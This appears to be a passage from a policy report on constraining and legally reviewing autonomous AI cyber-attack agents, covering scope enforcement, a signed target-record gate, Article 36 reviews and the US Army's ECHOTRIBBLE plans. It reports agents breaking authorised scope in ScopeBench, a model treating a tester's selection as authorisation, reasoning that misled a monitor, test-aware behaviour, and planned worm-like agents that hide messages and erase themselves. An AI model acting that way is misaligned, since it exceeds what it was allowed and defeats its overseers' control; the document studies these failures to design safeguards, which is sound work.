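An agent can act only through its tools, so developers can limit the tools as well as train the model. If the tools cannot send commands to a hospital's server, the agent cannot disable the server, even if it classifies the hospital as a headquarters with high confidence. Security companies have the most practice with such limits, because clients pay them to break into systems that are in use.

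### Scope in authorised penetration tests

In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to attack its own systems, usually to find weaknesses. Some clients also want to verify that they comply with a policy, as Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) note in a guide for the US standards agency NIST. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of an industry standard, separates the scope (what the testers will test) from the rules of engagement (how they will test it), and an agent's instructions need both.

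The *Penetration Testing Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) calls for an approved plan that lists the systems to be tested and gives start and end dates. The parties must also write rules of engagement before the test. Such rules usually forbid some effects and explain how to stop the test. For example, RMA Security's *Rules of Engagement Template* allows testers to prove that they could read data but not to change or delete it, and either side can halt the test immediately.

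The testers also need proof that the client owns the systems, or they might break into a stranger's. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an AI agent for penetration testing and runs it only against web domains that the customer has verified they own. The customer can verify a domain by adding a DNS record or placing a code on the website. Verification extends to all sub-domains, so a customer who verifies example.com can also test billing.example.com. This proves only that the customer owns the domain name, and a different company may be running the machine behind it.

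XBOW's *Scope configuration*, the manual for another testing product, describes a list that blocks every domain the customer has not entered. The list also has a middle category for domains the agent may visit but not test, such as an outside login service that the website being tested relies on.

The most detailed requirements are in OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS, 2026), an early version from a foundation that publishes free security guidance. It requires a scope check before each action, a list of permitted actions that software enforces outside the model, a kill switch, and tamper-evident logs. If a person takes too long to decide, the system must default to safe behaviour. APTS only recommends awareness of systems that several customers share, but an armed force should make that a requirement, because military and civilian users may share a server. APTS has no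 certification body and lets companies assess themselves, so a company's claim to comply is weak evidence that it does.

### Why written limits are not enough

An agent's scope is easy to write into its instructions, but agents often go outside it. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often, using 30 hacking tasks that an agent can complete only by leaving its scope. In one, the agent has an ordinary helpdesk login and must retrieve a code from a ticket it is not allowed to see. The agent could read the ticket by reassigning it to itself, but its instructions forbid changing a ticket's owner. It should try the permitted routes and then give up.

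The eight models stayed in scope in 34.4 to 86.7 per cent of runs. The model that stayed in scope most often was also one of the two weakest at hacking. It completed only 12.2 per cent of the tasks when there were no limits, so it may often have failed to get far enough to break a limit. The stronger models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed in scope in 70 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 34.4 per cent, although Opus 4.8 was better at hacking.

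Caldwell and colleagues could prove a violation in 227 of the 1,440 runs with a scope, because the agent submitted a code it could only have obtained by breaking that scope. An AI judge flagged 331 more. An expert reviewed 50 of the flagged runs and found a real violation in 36, which suggests that agents broke their scope in about a third of all runs. The rate would probably be lower in tasks that an agent can complete legitimately.

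More formal wording did not reliably reduce violations. Half the runs with a scope stated it in a casual message and half in a formal document with rules of engagement, and the violation rates were similar overall. In 46 runs the agent obtained the code by a forbidden action and never handed it in. Some of these agents had realised they were out of scope and gone back to look for a permitted route, but in a war the forbidden action might already have taken down a clinic's server.

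People can also widen an agent's scope without meaning to. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human testers working with language models, describes a model that suggested an out-of-scope network as a next step. The tester selected the suggestion, and the model treated this as authorisation. It carried on even after recognising that the network was not in the original scope. A tired officer picking an option from a screen could add a target to a military operation in the same way. The target list should therefore change only when someone with the authority to approve targets formally approves a new one.

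The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants technical controls, including blocks on destructive commands and filters on outgoing traffic, to enforce an agent's limits. A filter can only enforce the list it has been given, and that list may be wrong, so the Alliance is too optimistic when it says the filters should make it impossible for the agent to leave its scope.

It will sometimes be unclear whether the list covers a system. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes having a second model, which does not generate text, compare each newly discovered system with the written scope. This model always gives the same verdict for the same system and scope, and it refers doubtful cases to a person. Consistency makes the verdicts easier to audit, but it also means the model can repeat the same mistake every time. An army's check would be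 harder to automate, because establishing whether soldiers use a server is much harder than establishing whether the server is on a list.

### Limits that legal scholars propose

Requiring proof of ownership doesn't help when the target belongs to an enemy, but the other limits are still useful. Legal scholars have proposed similar limits for autonomous cyber operations, partly by adapting ideas from the debate about autonomous weapons. Each limit mainly helps the attacker meet one or two of its duties.

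| Proposed limit | Duty it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| The agent may attack only systems that fit an approved target profile | Verifying the target |
| The permission to attack ends after a set time | Verifying the target, because evidence goes out of date |
| The agent must reach a minimum accuracy before it acts | Resolving doubt about civilian objects |
| The agent gives priority to data that people consider reliable | Verifying the target |
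| The agent shuts down if an important safety feature degrades | Minimising incidental harm |
| A person can take over or abort the task | Cancelling or suspending the attack |
| The agent's ability to learn during the operation is restricted | Choosing means whose effects planners can foresee |

A minimum accuracy requirement can give false confidence because the share of an agent's targets that are really military also depends on how rare military servers are where it is looking. Suppose a network has 1,000 servers, of which the army uses 20, and an agent correctly classifies 95 per cent of both military and civilian servers. It will identify 19 of the army's servers but also label 49 of the 980 civilian servers as military, so 72 per cent of the servers on its target list will be civilian.

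Human override is only as good as the connection to the agent. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, give it a full score if a designated operator can abort at any time, and half if the abort command needs a channel that may be unavailable. They also score how well the attackers understand the system (U) and whether they can list its targets in advance (P). The last two scores are for how much time people have before an action becomes irreversible (T) and whether someone outside the unit can review the log (A). With O for override, the total is:

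0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The weights are illustrative, and Nayak and colleagues warn against relying on the total alone. A precise target profile does not make up for being unable to stop the agent, yet a system with 0.60 for override and the maximum score for everything else totals 0.88. That is above their example threshold of 0.875, although the threshold is based on an override score of about 0.93.

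Restrictions on learning are meant to keep the agent the same as the one its reviewers examined. But new material that a language model reads during a run can change what it classifies as a military server, even if its weights stay the same. The approved description of the target therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

### A signed target record

One design that combines these limits uses a target record, which people sign and software checks. It is an illustration, and the example is the rented server that runs an army's fuel and ammunition schedules beside a clinic's appointment system. The attackers' record might contain:

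- **System:** the army's compartment on the server, with its network address and a digital certificate that only this compartment holds.
- **Evidence:** delivery schedules seen in the compartment, and an invoice to an army unit from a separate source.
- **Date of the evidence:** Monday, 08:00.
- **Permitted effects:** interrupt the scheduling service, delete nothing, and leave the clinic's compartment alone.
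- **Expiry:** Wednesday, 08:00.

The commander approves the record with a digital signature, a code that identifies the signer and no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The signature matters because a technical limit does not show who had the right to set it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about limits that an organisation writes for its own agents. It proposes signed legal documents that software evaluates whenever an agent acts, and includes a military mission plan among the uses. Hinotoi-agent (2026), a contributor to the OWASP standard, set a simpler precedent by adding an optional appendix with a template for machine-readable rules of engagement.

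A separate program, the gate, stands between the agent and its tools. The design works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action. If the action is consequential, meaning that it would enter another system or change, interrupt or delete something there, the tool cannot run without the gate's permission.
2. The gate confirms that the signature is valid and the record has not expired. It reads the target's address and certificate itself and compares them with the record. It also checks that the record permits the proposed effect.
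3. If anything has changed, the gate blocks the action and suspends the record. A person examines the new facts, and the agent can continue only under a newly signed record. If nobody responds, the action stays blocked.
4. The gate logs the record it used, what it found, its decision and what the agent did next. The log is stored where the agent cannot change it.

The gate should not rely on the agent's description of the target, which could mislead it as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

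The record also has to cover other computers that the agent may have to pass through on the way to the target. XBOW has a category of domains that an agent may visit but not test. Similarly, the record could let the agent pass through a listed machine but forbid it to change settings or stop services there. This would help the attackers take constant care along the way.

### The address changes hands

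Suppose the commander signs the record at 10:00 on Monday. That evening the army cancels its contract, and the hosting company gives the army's old address to the clinic, which needs a second compartment for its growing appointment system. The agent reaches that address at 02:00 on Tuesday.

An agent given only the address would find that address on its target list and attack the clinic. A formal order, a commander's approval and a log would not prevent this, because all three would refer to the right address. The gate blocks the attack because the certificate is different, even though the address matches. In the morning the analysts learn that the army has left. If they find the army's schedules on another server, they have to gather evidence about that server and ask for a new signature.

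The change might instead come at 02:03, after the agent has entered the army's compartment but before it interrupts anything. A single check at the start would miss this, but the gate catches it by checking again before the interruption. Programmers call the mistake of relying on the earlier check a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Auditable AI's *PRE Coverage* describes a test for plans in which an agent acts on a changeable fact without reading it again. Perhaps a second still passes between the gate's last check and the action, much less than the sixteen hours between the commander's approval and the agent's arrival.

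The commander wanted to stop deliveries for a week, but the record expires on Wednesday. The interruption therefore has to be reversible, and the agent has to end it when the record expires unless the commander has signed a renewal. This gives the commander a reason to review the evidence again during the attack.

### What the check misses

The gate compares the target with the record, so it cannot detect a record that was wrong from the start. If an informant lied and the compartment belongs to a food wholesaler, the address and certificate will match and the gate will allow the attack. The signature proves who approved the record, not that its contents are true. It may make matters worse if officers stop questioning a record once it is signed.

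The agent can provide some protection here, because it may be the first to see what is inside the compartment. If it finds orders for school meals where it expected ammunition, it should be able to suspend the record by itself and so stop the attack. It should never be able to authorise an attack, however confident it is. This arrangement gets some benefit from the agent's judgement without depending on it.

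An unknown civilian dependency is harder to catch. Suppose a civilian hospital gets its oxygen from the same depot as the army and orders it through the army's scheduling service. The hospital is not on the server, so the gate's checks won't reveal the dependency. Somebody would have to ask how the depot works, or notice after the attack begins that the hospital's deliveries have stopped. If the interruption is reversible, the attackers can at least restore the service.

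The gate may also miss a new civilian user, such as a pharmacy that the hosting company puts in a third compartment, because the army's address and certificate stay the same. The gate could compare the current users with those in the record, but a shared server usually keeps its customers from seeing each other.

Finally, the army might stop using the compartment but leave it running. Only the record's expiry date limits this error, and the right date depends on how quickly the evidence becomes outdated. If planners think there is a 2 per cent chance each day that the army will stop using the compartment, the chance that it is still using it is 98 per cent after one day, 87 per cent after a week and 55 per cent after 30 days. The daily figure would be a guess, but having to state one would make it harder to justify a record that lasts for months.

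### Recording how specific the order was

The gate's log records what the agent did but not how much of it the commander had decided. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) proposes a scale that would show this, though the paper is about civilian hackers. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation.

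A volunteer who gives an agent a broad goal and goes to bed does not clearly meet either test, because the agent makes the later decisions. Saito and colleagues conclude that the guidance would put the volunteer in the same category as someone who designs or finances weapons, although the volunteer launched an attack. They trace part of the problem to how much the person settled at the outset, and divide this into five levels:

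| Level | What the person specifies | What the agent chooses | Example, based on theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing significant | Carry out this plan against this computer |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The exact technique | Use this type of method against this computer |
| 3 | Target | The method | Stop this computer from controlling fuel distribution at the base |
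| 4 | A group or area of targets | Which targets, and the method | Disrupt fuel distribution at this base |
| 5 | An objective | Everything else | Reduce the fuel supply of an army's logistics network |

The level describes the order, so the same agent can run at any level. The important boundary for target verification is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, a person has named the target, so analysts can prepare a record before the run. From level 4, the agent picks the target, so a signed record for it cannot exist until the agent has found it.

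Saito and colleagues want companies that host agents to log the level of each deployment, along with the model and the customer. They say current AI governance methods do not record the level. They acknowledge serious obstacles. Hackers can run agents on their own computers, and a hosting company would gain nothing from keeping evidence that might expose it to liability. Users could misrepresent how specific their orders were, and the logs would need protection against tampering.

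The levels can also be hard to apply. Saito and colleagues' main example is a hacker who directs agents at the network of a Russian military logistics provider. They place this at level 5, but it sounds like level 4, because the hacker has chosen an organisation and left the agents to find targets inside it. Saito and colleagues accept that the scale would need rules for borderline cases.

Some of these obstacles are smaller for an army, which can require its units to use its own platform and log every order. Investigators could then see whether a person or the agent had chosen a clinic's server as the target. The level would not show whether the choice was sensible, because a detailed order to attack the wrong server is still level 1.

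The log also has to record the original order separately from approvals given during the run, which the scale does not count. Saito and colleagues expect those approvals to protect people less as agents get better at framing the options. The tester in *Beyond Automation* selected an out-of-scope network by approving the model's suggestion. A log that recorded only the approval would make it look as though the tester had chosen the network unprompted. Nayak and colleagues would give full marks only to a log that a body outside the unit can review, which is sensible because the unit may have made the mistake.

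### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

Armies want agents because agents can cope with situations nobody foresaw. If every surprise stops the agent, an army might do as well with scripted malware like Stuxnet, whose fixed conditions are at least predictable. This is a serious objection to limiting everything the agent does, but a weaker one to a target record, which leaves the agent free to change its method. If a password no longer works or a tool fails, the agent can look for another route through the systems the record covers.

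The record does restrict an agent that finds a new target during the run. An army could handle this by giving the agent a broad goal for the search and a narrow one for the attack. The agent would use read-only tools to search for logistics servers, then send the analysts a list with its evidence. It could attack only the servers for which it received a signed record. The search also needs its own limits, because reading can intrude on civilians, as when Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 systems. OWASP places the discovery of new targets in its most demanding tier.

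A target that keeps changing is harder to verify. If the hosting company moves the army's compartment to a new address every night, a strict check against the recorded address will fail every night. The planners could accept a new address as long as the certificate is the same, because the certificate is better evidence of who is using the compartment. Each exception allows some lawful attacks that the strict check would block, but also some mistaken ones. The planners should choose the exceptions before the run, when nobody is in a hurry to finish it.

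The worst conflict arises when an agent loses contact with headquarters. The gate can travel with the agent and keep checking addresses and expiry times, but it cannot receive notice that the commander has withdrawn the record. The army could require a renewal every six hours and have the agent stop if none arrives, but a broken connection would then end a lawful attack. Without that requirement, the agent might continue an attack the commander had cancelled. Stopping is the better default for a long run near civilian systems. The army could allow more time against an isolated military network, where an outdated decision is less likely to hurt civilians.

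The law does not require an army to attack, so a limit that stops an agent from attacking a lawful target may lose the army some military advantage but breaches no duty to civilians. That favours strict limits. However, commanders who find their agents useless may turn to bombs, which could do civilians more harm, and Rule 116 requires them to compare the two. The law also requires only feasible precautions, and military considerations count in deciding what is feasible, so it does not demand limits so strict that no operation can succeed. But checking a certificate takes very little time, and an army whose agent skipped that check would struggle to argue that the check was not feasible.

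It is still unclear how many lawful attacks a gate would block. Caldwell and colleagues suggest using ScopeBench to compare the same model with and without such controls. This would measure how many violations the controls prevent, but not how many legitimate successes they block, because none of ScopeBench's 30 tasks can be completed within the scope.

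## Testing an agent before use: legal review and targeting benchmarks

An army should find out how an agent behaves, with its limits in place, before releasing it on an enemy network. Most states also have a legal duty to examine it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal review covers all the international law that binds the state, including IHL and human rights law.

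During the treaty negotiations, some governments wanted an international body to assess new weapons. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that the proposal won little support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

### When a cyber agent needs a review

The treaty does not define "weapon". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reports wide agreement that the word covers any instrument a force can use to conduct attacks. The dispute over what counts as a cyber attack therefore affects what states must review. An agent built to disable operating systems is a weapon under France's view of attacks, but Denmark, which requires physical damage for an operation to count as an attack, could argue that it is not.

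That argument might not rule out a review, because Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare. Buchan takes these to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a surveillance system that supplies targeting information. An agent that only searches for logistics servers and sends analysts a list would qualify. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a search agent that is not an integral part of one.

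An agent that finds a server and attacks it in the same run is easier to classify because it resembles Israel's Iron Dome air defence. Buchan regards Iron Dome as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain leads from identifying a missile to engaging it.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) says a force should conduct a legal review of software from outside the military when acquiring it for use in conflict. This includes commercial models built for office work. The buyer cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's review. But the developer often holds most of the test data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can keep reviewers from seeing it.

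### What is known about states' reviews

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons, according to a count Buchan cites. Among states that have not joined, only the United States and Israel are known to do so. The United States treats reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel praises reviews but does not call them a customary duty.

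The ICRC derives a duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige every state to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, requiring a review only before a weapon enters service and only against IHL. Such a review of an American cyber agent would still cover the rules on targeting.

Very little is public about legal reviews of cyber tools, which states usually keep secret. In a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), Alec Tattersall, an Australian air force officer, and Damian Copeland, a specialist in weapons law, write that Britain and Australia consider cyber tools reviewable, and that the United States reviews those that are weapons. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

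Germany is more open than most states about how it conducts legal reviews. A defence ministry committee carries them out, and the German Government says their findings should guide operational planning. The government expects that developing a cyber tool will often coincide with planning the operation. This arrangement suits a tool built for a particular target, such as Stuxnet. But an agent built on a general-purpose model may attack dozens of different networks, so its reviewers cannot examine every target beforehand.

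### The nine parts of a review

Article 36 prescribes no method. Tattersall and Copeland propose a review in nine parts, which would apply as follows to an agent meant for use against an army's logistics servers:

1. **Design and performance.** Reviewers describe the model, the program that runs it, its tools, how it moves between machines and how a person can override it.
2. **Normal or expected use.** They state what the army will use the agent for, such as interrupting scheduling services. They do not have to foresee every misuse.
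3. **Need for a review.** They decide whether the agent is a new weapon, means or method, and which of its components to examine.
4. **Specific prohibitions.** They look for treaties on this type of weapon. None bans autonomous cyber tools, but the rules on booby-traps might cover code that causes harm when somebody opens an innocent-looking file.
5. **General rules of IHL.** They ask whether the agent can be aimed at military targets, whether its effects can be limited to them, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or severe environmental damage. If the agent takes over targeting decisions, they also consider proportionality and precautions.
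6. **Other international law.** They consider human rights, neutrality and any code the agent leaves on other people's computers. If a state classifies the agent as a weapon, sending it through a neutral country might engage the ban on moving munitions across neutral territory.
7. **Public interest and the Martens Clause.** This clause, which dates from 1899, invokes humanity and public conscience where no treaty applies. States disagree about whether it creates a separate duty.
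8. **Domestic law**, if necessary.
9. **Conclusion.** They approve the agent, reject it or approve it only under stated conditions.

For part 3, a state could examine only the components that directly enable an attack, or it could follow the practice for safety-critical software in aviation and examine any component whose failure could cause serious harm. The aviation approach is better for an agent because the agent might disable a civilian machine on the way to its target.

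### Testing how an agent applies the law

Legal reviewers of a rifle examine the weapon and presume that soldiers will use it lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails once software carries out part of the targeting. The review must then also test how the software handles targeting decisions. *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities* (Jevglevskaja, 2021) lists the use of targeting law in reviews among the "most burning questions".

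Tattersall and Copeland would convert each legal standard into a measurable one, set at or above the legal minimum. One of their examples is 98 to 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military objective, though the law sets no percentage. An agent's stated certainty can differ from its accuracy, so the test would have to check whether about 99 in 100 of the targets it rates as 99 per cent certain are military objectives.

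They propose testing in five steps:

1. Reviewers examine the code and the training data.
2. The agent runs against an isolated copy of the target system.
3. It runs on a cyber range, a simulated network that reproduces some of the target's surroundings.
4. The testers connect the range to a scale model of the physical equipment.
5. They try the agent, or parts of it, in a live environment, probably without the component that does the damage.

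An agent that fails goes back for changes. The live step is the most realistic and the most dangerous, as the 2026 incidents showed.

The first step reveals less about a language model than about ordinary software. Reviewers can read the program around the model and the limits in its tools, but the model itself consists of billions of numbers, with no readable rule about hospitals. Tattersall and Copeland would let reviewers rely on observed effects, perhaps with stronger statistical evidence. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".

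As an agent succeeds in more trials, luck becomes a less plausible explanation. But Buchan's concern still applies to untested conditions, because reviewers who do not know why an agent succeeds cannot tell what would make it fail.

### When a change requires a new review

The Tallinn Manual requires a new review after significant changes, but not after minor ones that leave a tool's operational effects the same. In Tattersall and Copeland's example, a tool receives a new exploit, a way of using a software flaw to get in. If the tool still has the same effect on the same network, the state may not consider it a new weapon. A different target, way of spreading or harmful component would require further review.

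Buchan also calls for a new review when a weapon changes materially, and disagrees that AI weapons need continuous review. Australia, by contrast, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan's rule works when engineers can predict what a change will do. Giving defensive software the ability to pursue intruders into their own networks is plainly a material change, while making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient is not.

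The effects of changing an agent are hard to predict. A small difference in training can change how readily a model stops, and its developer may not notice. It therefore makes sense to repeat the tests after every change and use the results to help decide whether lawyers must review the agent again.

| What changes | Why the earlier review may no longer hold | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A new version may judge the same evidence differently | Repeat all the targeting tests, and review again if the results or the expected use change |
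| The instructions | New wording may make the agent less willing to stop | Repeat the tests, and review again if the wording allows new targets or effects |
| The tools | A new tool may let the agent delete data or copy itself | Review again if the tool adds an effect or a way of spreading |
| The target network | The same action may harm different civilians | Review again if the network falls outside the approved conditions |

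Front-line units can make such changes faster than a ministry can review them. HLS PILAC, Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict, reports that the ICRC gathered experts in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss legal review when weapons development and modification are decentralised. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a legal adviser's advice to the commander could replace a formal review, but Buchan doubts that advisers in the field have the expertise to assess complex AI. One solution is to let units choose among configurations that reviewers have already tested, and to block any others.

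### A benchmark for military targeting

A benchmark lets reviewers compare models by scoring them on the same tasks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents one for military targeting. Three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, acted as nations in 90 simulated conflicts, which were set in three regions of the world and developed over many turns.

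Drinkall measured how often a model targets civilian objects and how often it targets dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military. Drinkall also measured the average and maximum of a simulated civilian casualty score.

All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with an average casualty score of 28.4. Gemini 2.5 chose an average of 0.90, with a score of 17.6. Across the simulations, the average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that ended after a few turns would have missed most of that increase.

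These models are now far behind the leading ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Drinkall also tested them as sold and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for the military would behave. The differences between models still matter because an army's choice of model affects its legal risk.

A high dual-use rate is a reason to look more closely but does not prove a violation, because a dual-use object can be a lawful target. The measures also concern the targets a model chooses, so they do not show whether it could work out from technical records who uses a server. ScopeBench is closer to cyber operations, but it tests whether an agent stays in scope rather than its ability to recognise a military target.

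A benchmark for cyber targeting would need simulated networks in which the testers know who uses each system and the agent has to find out. It should report wrongful attacks and missed lawful targets separately, because an agent that never attacks would get a perfect score if only wrongful attacks counted.

### What a test without errors proves

Suppose an agent attacks no wrong target in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is:

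(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1 per cent. An agent with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in such a test more than 95 per cent of the time.

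Even a low error rate adds up over many attacks. If each attack has an independent probability p of hitting the wrong target, the chance of at least one error in m attacks is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. The table shows this chance for an agent whose true error rate equals the bound, though the actual rate could be lower.

| Trials without an error | Upper bound on error rate | Chance of an error in 100 attacks | Chance of an error in 1,000 attacks |
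|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The army would need about 58,000 error-free trials to show that the chance of any error in 1,000 attacks is no more than 5 per cent. Tattersall and Copeland cite a US estimate that conventional munitions typically work 95 to 99 per cent of the time. That is a poor standard for verification, because a bomb that fails to explode leaves its target intact, while an agent that misidentifies its target destroys someone else's property.

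One error in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. If the developer then retrains the agent to remove the fault, the count strictly restarts from zero, because the earlier trials were run on a different agent.

Only trials in which the agent could have made the mistake should count. If 2,700 of 3,000 simulated networks contain only military machines, only the other 300 can test whether the agent mistakes a civilian server for a military one. The bound for that error is then 1 per cent.

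### Why the real error rate may be higher

Test trials are rarely independent. A tester might produce 3,000 trials by making 100 variations of each of 30 networks. If the agent understands one variation, it will probably understand the other 99, so these are worth much less than 99 new networks. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that would be equally informative as:

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

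Here k is the number of variations per network and r, between 0 and 1, is how strongly their results are correlated. With k = 100 and r = 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide as much information as about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Testers would have to estimate r, which is difficult if the agent has made no errors.

Errors in real operations can be correlated too. An agent that misreads one hosting company's records might in a single night disable every clinic that company serves. At the same average error rate, correlation makes an error-free campaign more likely, but a campaign that does go wrong will probably harm more people.

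Simulated networks also differ from real ones because outdated records, half-finished repairs and forgotten machines are hard to reproduce. The Lieber Institute describes realistic simulation as particularly complex for both cyber tools and AI. An enemy can also look for ways to deceive the agent. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that a targeting system mistakes it for a military vehicle. Trials against a passive network, however many are run, cannot measure how often an active enemy will succeed.

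A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. It might be more careful because it expects somebody to check its work, or more reckless because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Recklessness would make the test overstate the model's error rate in real use, as may have happened with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. Extra care would make the test understate that rate, which is more dangerous because a model with a clean test record could then make errors in real use.

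Testers can make simulations harder to recognise, and they can report separately the trials in which the agent mentioned a test. If the agent mentioned a test in 2,700 of 3,000 clean trials, only the other 300 are evidence of how it acts when it voices no suspicion, and the bound is again 1 per cent. The agent may also have suspected a test in some of those 300 without writing it down.

### What a review can certify

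A review can find an agent suitable for stated conditions of use. Buchan gives the example of an armed robot vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. Reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it is reliable. Australia's procedure similarly lets reviewers find a weapon generally lawful and add considerations for its use.

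For a cyber agent, the approval should name the model version, the instructions and the tools. It should also state the type of network, the permitted effects, the maximum length of a run and the error rate that the tests support. An army might approve an agent for interrupting services on isolated military networks but forbid its use in commercial data centres. If a unit uses the agent in a commercial data centre anyway, the review is not evidence that this use is lawful.

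Even within the approved conditions, a review cannot certify each attack. It may show that the agent recognises a clinic in 999 of 1,000 simulated cases, but not who will be using a particular server when an attack takes place. Reviewers also cannot weigh the harm to that server's users against the value of an attack that nobody has planned yet. The people who plan or decide upon the attack still have to answer those questions.

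Goussac and Liivoja describe the result of a review as legal advice that informs a wider decision. If reviewers conclude that a system's normal use would be unlawful, that advice should override any argument for using it. Even if they conclude that it would be lawful, officials may reject the system for technical, ethical or strategic reasons.

Reviewers who distrust an agent's judgement may approve it only for use under human supervision. They then have to test the supervisors too, by giving them realistic workloads and inserting wrong targets to see how many they catch. If an officer approves 200 targets an hour and misses half of the inserted wrong ones, supervision at that pace only halves the agent's error rate.

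## Human oversight: the US Army's plans for offensive agents

An officer can catch an agent's mistake only if the agent reports what it is doing and the officer can still stop it. The US Army is arranging to buy an offensive agent that would report very little. The programme, called ECHOTRIBBLE, belongs to Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations.

### What the ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe

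*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published by the investigative news site The Intercept, reports on documents the command circulated to potential contractors. The Army wants agents that navigate a network on their own, with the task of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Offensive missions are the main focus.

Neutralizing a target could include disabling the threat completely or temporarily, or deleting it from the target. The United States has not set a fixed threshold for when a loss of function counts as an attack, so a temporary shutdown may or may not trigger the full rules on targeting. Deletion is also harder to reverse, which matters if the system turns out to belong to a clinic.

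Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, describes agents that move from device to device like a computer worm. They would work in cloud systems and on machines with no outside connection, hide any messages they had to send, and erase themselves afterwards. In an example from slides shown to vendors in June, the software starts on one laptop, looks for nearby devices, including a tablet and computers with different operating systems, and builds a tailored copy of itself for each.

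*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the programme's public web page calls for a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight". The closest thing to human approval in the reported wording is "predefined triggers", which the Army could use to tell the agents what to attack and where. But the documents also call for "Self-Directed Behavior".

It is therefore unclear who would choose the targets. "Identified" targets could mean ones that analysts have already confirmed, in which case the agent would only have to recognise them, as Stuxnet did. But in the slides, the software "identifies other potential targets" by itself. If it may also attack those, a person would have approved only a description of the targets, and the agent would decide which systems match it.

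Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. This doesn't show that it has no safeguards, because armies rarely discuss them and a call for bids does not itself order an attack.

### How far the programme has got

ECHOTRIBBLE is a plan, and nobody has reported its use in an operation. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a non-profit that runs the effort with the command's technology centre, received 65 white papers from companies. Five companies presented their ideas in early October, and the assessors picked one on 8 October but did not name it publicly. A statement of work and a contract were to follow.

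In the June slides, the prototype was due about 23 November, six months after the start of work. That date looks too early, since the chosen company had no contract in mid-October and six months from then would be spring 2027. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, wrote that it was unclear whether the Army had obtained any AI hacking tool from the project.

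### The agents already at work

The Army already uses agents on its own networks. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for jobs such as data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, revealed it in August. By then 17 teams of agents were searching the Defense Department's network every day, and agents had also acted as attackers in exercises, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

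"Humans are all responsible for risk," Eubank said, and he said the command had not let any agent take on risk by itself. In October he again said that all work had a human in the loop. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that staff watch agents perform routine tasks and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may continue without supervision.

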